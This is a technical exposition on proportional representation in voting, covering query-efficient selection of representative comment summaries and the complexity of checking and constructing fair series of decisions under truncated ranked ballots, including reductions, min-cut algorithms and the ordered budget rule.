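The first approach is to fix all the questions in advance. Suppose the summary has room for two comments. Half of the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve both 2 and 3. Each comment has 50% support, but a representative summary must include comment 1. If no participant votes on more than one of the three, the platform cannot tell the three apart, and a random choice of two leaves out comment 1 a third of the time. To catch such cases among m comments, the platform has to ask about a number of pairs that grows with m².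 For some larger summaries, the number of questions grows at least as fast as m¹¹. With 197 comments, m¹¹ is about 10²⁵.

Choosing the questions as votes come in makes the task far easier. The platform starts with any k comments and shows each new participant these k and some others. A participant who approves j of the selected comments gets a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, and the platform swaps comments to raise the average score. It can stop when adding any other comment would raise the average by less than 1/k. The selection then provides justified representation, because if n/k of the n participants all approved the same comment but none of the selected ones, adding that comment would raise each of their scores by 1 and the average by at least 1/k.

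The proven bound on the number of participants needed now grows only slightly faster than m, but it also grows with k⁶ log k. For a summary of five comments, the bound is still in the millions, so Halpern and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer participants on data from 13 Polis discussions. They used 87 to 1,000 participants per discussion, 20 votes from each, and summaries of five, seven and ten comments. The algorithm met the stopping condition in 83% of cases. Ordinary approval voting failed to meet it in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

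A summary that falls short of the condition may still be representative, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The votes were also partly artificial, because most participants had skipped most comments and the researchers used a statistical model to fill in the gaps before running the test. They also removed comments with more than 60% approval, because those would have made representation too easy.

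In a test on 608 Reddit users and 2,135 comments, about a quarter of the users approved at most one of the ten comments picked by approval voting. When the score-based method picked the comments with full information, fewer than 10% of users approved at most one.

The platform can ask even fewer questions if it knows more about how opinions are structured. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) assumes that voters and candidates have positions in a space, that the distribution of voters is known, and that voters can say whether everything they approve lies within a given interval. Under these assumptions, the expected number of questions needed for a related form of representation doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

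## Checking proportionality over repeated decisions

A series of decisions can favor different groups of voters at different times, whereas a committee has to represent all its voters at once. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, by Noam Hazon, Leora Schmerler and Nicholas Teh, determines when such a series gives every group its fair share, first for complete rankings and then for truncated ballots. In one of its examples, annotators rank a language model's answers to a series of prompts, and one answer per prompt is used to train the model further.

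### One winner per round

In the model, n voters choose one winner in each of T rounds, and the same candidate can win more than once. In every round, each voter submits a new ranking of at least one candidate. Unranked candidates count as unacceptable. A voter may find a second choice nearly as good as the first in one round and a poor substitute in the next. Each voter therefore has a *cutoff* in each round, which is the number of candidates, counting from the top of the ranking, that the voter approves. Nobody else knows these cutoffs, so the goal is to find a series of winners that is fair whatever the cutoffs are.

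For given cutoffs, a group *agrees* in a round if all its members approve the same candidate. A round *represents* the group if at least one member approves the winner, and this member can differ from round to round. With n voters and T rounds, a group of s voters that agrees in every round has a claim to be represented in T·s/n rounds, rounded down. For example, a quarter of the voters would have a claim to three rounds out of twelve.

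- The *proportional requirement* is that, whatever cutoff each voter has in each round, every group that agrees in all rounds gets at least the number of rounds it has a claim to.
- The *one-round requirement* is that every such group with a claim to one or more rounds gets at least one.

The paper calls these all-rank-wPJR and all-rank-wJR. The "w" stands for "weak", because a group has a claim only if its members agree in every round. With complete rankings, the one-round requirement is a version of local stability for repeated decisions.

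Separate cutoffs make the requirements stricter than a shared cutoff does, but they can also make them easier to check. Suppose w wins a round in which one voter ranks a > w > b and another ranks b > a > w. If the first voter's cutoff is one and the second's is two, both approve a and neither approves w. With a shared cutoff of one, they approve no candidate in common, and with a shared cutoff of two, the first voter approves w. For complete rankings of three candidates at fixed points on a line, Hazon and colleagues prove that checking is coNP-complete when all voters share a cutoff that can change between rounds, but takes polynomial time when each voter has a separate one. Teh's *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) gives a similar result for approval ballots, where checking three standard requirements is coNP-complete but checking a stronger one takes polynomial time.

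### The two sets that decide a violation

To check whether a series of winners treats a group unfairly, one looks for the cutoffs under which the group agrees in every round but is represented in as few rounds as possible.

With complete rankings, a group can always agree, because its members can approve everyone, including the winner, and the round then represents them. They can agree without approving the winner only if they all prefer some candidate c to the winner. Each member can then approve only c and the candidates they rank above c. The minimum number of rounds that represent the group is therefore the number of rounds with no candidate that all its members prefer to the winner.

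A voter who submits a truncated ballot can approve only candidates they listed, so a group can agree on a candidate only if every member listed that candidate. Two sets now matter for each voter i and round j.

- L(i, j) contains all the candidates on the voter's list.
- B(i, j) contains the listed candidates whom the voter can approve without also approving the winner. These are the candidates above the winner or, if the winner is not on the list, the whole list.

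| List in a round that w wins | L | B |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > w | a, b, w | a, b |
| b > w > a | a, b, w | b |
| a | a | a |
| w > b | b, w | none |

A group S can agree in every round exactly when, in each round, some candidate belongs to L(i, j) for every member i. If so, the fewest rounds that can represent the group is

q(S) = the number of rounds j in which no candidate belongs to B(i, j) for every member i.

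To see why, note first that if the members' B sets share a candidate in some round, every member's approval can stop at that candidate, so nobody approves the winner. Conversely, if the members agree on a candidate and none of them approves the winner, that candidate is ranked above the winner on every list that includes the winner, and so belongs to every B set. The series of winners violates the proportional requirement if some group that can agree in every round has T·s − n·q(S) ≥ n, which means that the group falls at least one round short.

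In the next example, four voters choose between a and b in six rounds, and a wins every time.

| Voter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b > a | b > a |
| 2 | b | a > b | b > a |
| 3 and 4 | a > b | a > b | a > b |

Voters 1 and 2 are half of the electorate. If they had completed their lists in round 1, they would have a claim to three rounds, but only the first two would have to represent them, so the series would violate the proportional requirement. With the ballots as cast, they have no candidate in common in round 1, so they lose the whole claim. Individually, each has a claim to one round and gets it, and every round represents any group that includes voter 3 or 4. The series therefore meets the requirement.

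Losing a claim to three rounds because of one short ballot is harsh. A stricter version of the requirement, which also covers groups that agree in only some rounds, would entitle the pair to two rounds, based on the five in which they can agree.

As with local stability, truncation can only remove violations, because adding names to the end of a list never shrinks L or B. A series that meets either requirement for some completion therefore also meets it for the truncated ballots. The converse also holds for the one-round requirement, because putting a missing winner directly below the list leaves B unchanged. If no round represents a group, its members' B sets share a candidate in every round. Their lists then share that candidate too, which automatically satisfies the condition about agreement. A group can lose its claim as voters 1 and 2 did only under the proportional requirement.

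### Omitting one candidate or two

When preferences are unrestricted, checking either requirement is coNP-complete even for complete rankings, as long as there are three or more candidates. Truncation can therefore affect the complexity only where complete rankings are easy to check, mainly when preferences are single-peaked. The line of candidates may change from round to round, as long as it is known. A truncated ballot counts as single-peaked if the unranked candidates can be added below the ranked ones in some order that makes the complete ranking single-peaked on that line.

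With complete single-peaked rankings, a group's members all prefer the same other candidate to the winner exactly when their favorites all lie on the same side of the winner. The one-round requirement is therefore simple to check by recording, for each voter in each round, whether the favorite was to the left of the winner, to the right or the winner itself. If no round represents a group, its members have identical records in which their favorites never win, so it is enough to count the voters who share each such record. The proportional requirement takes more work, but an algorithm described below checks it in polynomial time.

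If there are at least three candidates and each voter omits at most one, one can add the missing candidate at the end of each incomplete ballot and use the algorithm for complete rankings. A single-peaked voter's last choice is always at one end of the line, so every ballot lists all the candidates between the two ends, and every group can agree on one of them. Adding the missing candidate doesn't change B, because that candidate comes either after the winner or, if it is the winner, after everyone else.

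Two omissions are enough to make checking coNP-complete. Suppose the candidates stand in the order a, b, w and w wins. One voter's complete ranking is a > b > w and another's is b > w > a. Both prefer b to w, so both can approve b without approving w. This is still possible if the first voter leaves out only w. If the first voter also leaves out b, a is the only candidate both voters rank, and the second voter can't approve a without also approving w.

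The first voter's B set has shrunk from a and b to a alone. To get the same set from a complete ranking, the voter would have to rank a > w > b, which isn't single-peaked on the line. Short lists from single-peaked voters can therefore reproduce conflicts that complete single-peaked rankings rule out.

| Single-peaked ballots | One-round requirement | Proportional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | polynomial | polynomial |
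| Three or more candidates, at most one omitted per ballot | polynomial | polynomial |
| Three candidates, up to two omitted | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Four or more candidates, exactly two omitted on every ballot | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| One name on every ballot | polynomial | polynomial |
| Three candidates, one or two names on every ballot | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Two candidates, at most one ballot per round with a single name | polynomial | polynomial |
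| Two candidates, up to two such ballots per round | polynomial | coNP-complete |

In the fourth row, the number of candidates is fixed and all lists have the same length, so the difficulty doesn't depend on some voters listing more names than others.

### The reduction on a three-vertex graph

The hardness proofs start from the NP-complete *independent set problem*, which asks whether a graph has a given number of vertices with no edge between any two of them. For three candidates, the reduction turns a graph with N vertices and a target of K₀ into a series of rounds as follows.

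1. Add N new vertices without edges. The target rises to K = N + K₀, because all the new vertices can join any independent set.
2. Each vertex becomes a voter and each edge becomes a round. If there are fewer than two edges, add rounds in which all these voters list a > b. The series of winners to check has w in every round.
3. In the round for an edge, the voter for one end lists only a, the voter for the other end lists b > w > a, and all other vertex voters list a > b.
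4. Add voters who list w > b > a in every round, until there are K·T voters in all.

Suppose the question is whether a graph with vertices 1, 2 and 3, and edges joining 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, has two vertices that are not joined. With three new vertices, the target is K = 5. The election has two rounds, so it needs ten voters.

| Voter | Round 1 (edge 1–2) | Round 2 (edge 2–3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a > b |
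| 2 | b > w > a | b > w > a |
| 3 | a > b | a |
| 4, 5 and 6 | a > b | a > b |
| 7 to 10 | w > b > a | w > b > a |

Five voters are half of the electorate, so they have a claim to one of the two rounds. Voters 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 can agree on alternative *a* in both rounds without any of them approving *w*. They are then unrepresented in both rounds, so the series violates both requirements. This group exists because vertices 1 and 3 are not joined.

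Every other group of five or more includes a joined pair or one of voters 7 to 10. For example, voters 1 and 2 have only a in common in round 1, and voter 2 approves w before reaching a, so round 1 represents any group that includes both. Voters 7 to 10 rank w first, so both rounds represent any group that includes one of them.

If an edge also joins 1 and 3, every pair of vertices is joined. The election then has three rounds and 15 voters, and a group of five still has a claim to one round. In the third round, voter 1 lists only a and voter 3 lists b > w > a, so the round represents any group that includes both of them, and the violation disappears.

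The new vertices ensure that no group of voters representing vertices has a claim to more than one round, because there are only six such voters, fewer than 2K. Without them, a large group might have a claim to two rounds and get only one, which would violate the proportional requirement even if the group included a joined pair.

In each of these rounds, only one ballot omits two candidates, and everyone lists a. The problem can therefore be hard even when nearly all ballots are nearly complete and every group has a candidate in common.

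### Short lists and two candidates

If every ballot names only one alternative, two voters agree in every round only if their ballots are identical each time. To check proportionality, one can therefore group voters who cast the same sequence of ballots and test each group as a whole. Its subgroups don't need separate tests because they are represented in the same rounds as the full group, which has the largest claim to representation.

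Checking proportionality is hard even with three candidates, a, b and w, when voters list up to two names. The proof represents each vertex of a graph by a voter and each edge by a round. In an edge's round, the voter for one end lists only a, the voter for the other end lists only b, and the remaining vertex voters list both. No vertex voter lists w. A group containing both ends of an edge therefore has no name in common in that edge's round, while the voters for an independent set have a name in common in every edge's round.

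The preferences in this construction are also *single-crossing*, meaning that the voters can be ordered so that, for any two candidates, those who prefer the first are all at one end and those who prefer the second are all at the other. If the same order works in every round and rankings are complete, checking proportionality takes polynomial time. If the first and last members of a group both prefer a candidate to the winner, so does everyone between them. These voters can all join the group without increasing the number of rounds that represent it, so it is enough to test the n(n + 1)/2 groups of consecutive voters. This argument fails with truncated ballots, because a voter in the middle may have left that candidate unranked.

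With two candidates, the one-round requirement remains easy to check however voters truncate their ballots. A group unrepresented in every round can include only voters whose first choice never wins. These voters all rank the losing candidate first in every round, so they agree with each other, and checking the requirement only involves counting them.

The proportional requirement is harder to check because a group loses its claim to a round when two of its members list different single names, as happened to voters 1 and 2 in the six-round example. If only one ballot in a round has a single name, every group can still agree on that name because everyone else lists both candidates, but if one voter lists only a and another only b, no group that includes both can agree. In the reduction, each edge supplies such a pair, and further rounds ensure that each vertex voter is represented in exactly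 D rounds, with different rounds for different voters. An independent set of s voters is then represented in D·s rounds but has a claim to D·s plus s/K rounded down, so it falls short exactly when it has at least K members. Completing the single-name ballots would remove the difficulty, because every complete ranking of two candidates is single-peaked.

### Searching with a minimum cut

The algorithm for the proportional requirement searches for the group that maximizes T·s − n·q(S). Each voter in the group adds T to this value, and each round that must represent the group subtracts n. A round subtracts n only once, even if several voters force it to be counted.

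This is a *minimum-cut problem*, closely related to the maximum flow problem for k-approval described earlier. The network has a pipe of capacity T from the source to each voter and a pipe of capacity n from each round to the sink. Each voter is also connected to the rounds that voter forces by pipes too large to be worth cutting. A cut puts each voter and round on either the source's side or the sink's side, and its size is the total capacity of the pipes from the source's side to the sink's side. The voters on the source's side form the group. Leaving a voter out of the group adds T to the cut and each round the group forces adds n, so the smallest cut gives the best group.

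The network must represent which rounds each voter forces regardless of who else joins the group. With complete single-peaked rankings, this is possible once one member v is fixed. Another voter then forces a round exactly when the winner is that voter's favorite, v's favorite, or someone between them. If no member forces the round, all the members' favorites are on the same side of the winner, so the group can agree on someone else. Trying each voter as v requires computing n minimum cuts.

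Ballots with two or more omissions don't follow this pattern. For example, a fixed member who lists a > b doesn't conflict with a voter who lists only a or with one who lists b > w > a, but those two voters conflict with each other. Hazon and colleagues therefore first decide which voters with two or more omissions belong to the group.

1. A voter is *deeply truncated* if the voter omits at least two candidates in some round. With two candidates, one omission is enough.
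2. Two deeply truncated voters have the same type if their L sets and B sets coincide in every round. If a violating group includes one voter of a type, all the others of that type can join without changing q(S), and the group's claim can only grow. The algorithm therefore includes either all voters of a type or none of them. With θ types, there are 2^θ combinations to try.
3. For each combination, the algorithm checks that its members have a listed candidate in common in every round. It then removes all other voters who could not agree with them.
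4. It tests the combination on its own and then runs a minimum cut for each remaining voter as the fixed member.

In the ten-voter example, only voters 1 and 3 are deeply truncated. They are of different types, so θ = 2 and there are four combinations. If both are in the group and voter 4 is the fixed member, voters 5 and 6 can join without forcing a round. The group's value is then 2 × 5 = 10, which equals n, so there is a violation. Adding voter 2 would add 2 to the value but force both rounds, which would subtract 20.

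The running time is 2^θ times a polynomial in the numbers of voters, candidates and rounds, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in θ. If almost everyone ranks almost every candidate, θ is small. But a voter who ranks three of eleven candidates is deeply truncated, and two voters count as one type only if their relevant sets are the same in every round. When voters submit ordinary short lists, θ may be close to the number of voters, and the algorithm is then no better than trying every group.

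If there are few rounds, a simpler search works for any preferences. For each round, it guesses a candidate the group agrees on and whether every member can approve that candidate without approving the winner. The largest group that fits the guesses consists of all voters whose lists allow them. With m candidates there are 2m − 1 possible guesses per round, so three candidates and ten rounds give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million, all of which a computer can test. With few candidates, the hard cases therefore need many rounds.

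### The lower bound and the refuted hypothesis

Hazon and colleagues also prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm for either requirement can reduce the factor 2^θ to 2^o(θ), even with three candidates. Here o(θ) means an exponent that grows more slowly than θ, such as √θ. In the reduction above, only the original vertices can produce deeply truncated voters, so θ is at most the number of vertices. An algorithm with the smaller factor could therefore find independent sets in subexponential time, which the hypothesis rules out.

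The refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 removed the basis for this bound. Besides OpenAI's algorithm, an internal Claude model found a second one, presented in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation also gives subexponential algorithms for the independent set problem, so the intermediate step fails too. The elections that the reduction constructs can now be checked in subexponential time by working on the original graph instead.

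This doesn't provide a faster check for elections in general. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the weblog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that refuting the hypothesis does not refute its consequences. For example, the new algorithm does not improve on known algorithms for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables. A faster check of proportionality would need a translation that keeps the number of variables close to θ. But the formula would also have to describe which other voters join the group, and there may be far more than θ of them. Whether a 2^o(θ) algorithm exists remains open.

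The coNP-completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis. Unless P = NP, neither requirement can be checked in polynomial time, so no algorithm can replace 2^θ with a polynomial in θ.

Some other lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have replacements that need only the weaker assumption that W[1]-complete problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) collects such bounds and proves seven more for graph problems and set systems. The bound on θ would need a new proof under this weaker assumption.

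The refutation also makes no practical difference to checking a real series of decisions. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Constructing a fair series

Checking whether a series of decisions meets the proportional requirement can be hard on truncated single-peaked ballots, but the *ordered budget rule* always constructs a series that does, in polynomial time. The rule requires the number of rounds as input, but not the voters' future preferences.

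1. Every voter starts with T + 1 units of money.
2. In each round, the voters line up by the position of their favorites, from left to right.
3. The rule collects n units in this order, taking all of a voter's money before moving on to the next.
4. The last voter to pay chooses the winner.

In the ten-voter example, each voter starts with three units and each round costs ten. In round 1, voters 1, 3 and 4 pay three units each and voter 5 pays one, so voter 5's favorite, a, wins. In round 2, voter 5 pays the remaining two units, voters 6 and 2 pay three each and voter 7 pays two, so w wins. The group of five that was neglected when w won both rounds now gets the first round.

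To see why the rule works, suppose all members of a group prefer the same other candidate to the winner. Their favorites are then all on the same side of the winner, who is the last payer's favorite. If they are to the right, the group pays nothing in this round. If they are to the left, the group pays everything it has left, which is less than n, and this can happen only once. In every other round the group pays at most n. The group started with (T + 1)·s units, and the whole electorate has only n units left at the end. The number of rounds that represent the group is therefore at least (T + 1)·s/n − 1, rounded up, which is never less than its claim.

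The guarantee still holds when voters truncate their ballots. The rule uses only first choices and the line, so it picks the same winners for the truncated ballots as for any single-peaked completion. A series of decisions that meets the requirement for a completion also meets it for the truncated ballots.

The *method of equal shares* meets the proportionality requirement for a shared cutoff that may change between rounds, without any restriction on preferences. Each voter starts with a budget of T/n units, and each winner costs one unit. The rule raises the cutoff until some candidate's supporters can afford the cost, which they share as equally as their budgets allow. With complete rankings, the rule always finds such a candidate because every voter approves every candidate once the cutoff is high enough.

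The rule can fail to elect anyone when voters submit short lists. If four voters each list a different candidate and there are two rounds, each candidate has only half a unit of support, and winning takes one. Hazon and colleagues therefore add a step in which the rule elects some voter's first choice without using up any voter's support. The proof still works, because a group with fewer winners than it is entitled to would have at least one unit left and a candidate in common, which is enough to elect a winner.

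Another rule protects *solid coalitions*, groups whose members rank the same set of candidates at the top of their ballots, in any order. If three voters submit the lists "a > b", "a" and "b > a", only the first and third form a solid coalition for a and b, because the second leaves b unranked. The rule keeps its guarantee if it counts only voters whose lists are long enough.

| Requirement | Constructing a series, truncated ballots | Checking, complete rankings | Checking, truncated ballots |
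|---|---|---|---|
| Solid coalitions, one shared cutoff throughout | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Proportional, shared cutoff that varies by round | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Proportional, separate cutoffs, single-peaked ballots | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |

An organizer who uses one of these rules can publish its steps as proof that the series is fair. Checking matters when the winners were chosen some other way, such as by negotiation. A neglected group can prove its complaint by naming its members, but there is probably no equally short proof that no such group exists.

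Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no series that meets the requirement for separate cutoffs. Suppose four voters have the same preferences in two rounds: a > b > c > d, b > c > d > a, c > d > a > b and d > a > b > c. Any two winners leave at least two voters whose first choice never wins. These two voters have a claim to one round, but in each round there is another candidate they both prefer to the winner. If all four voters list only their top two names, electing a and then c meets both requirements. The second and fourth voters don't get their first choice, but they list no candidate in common, so they have no joint claim.
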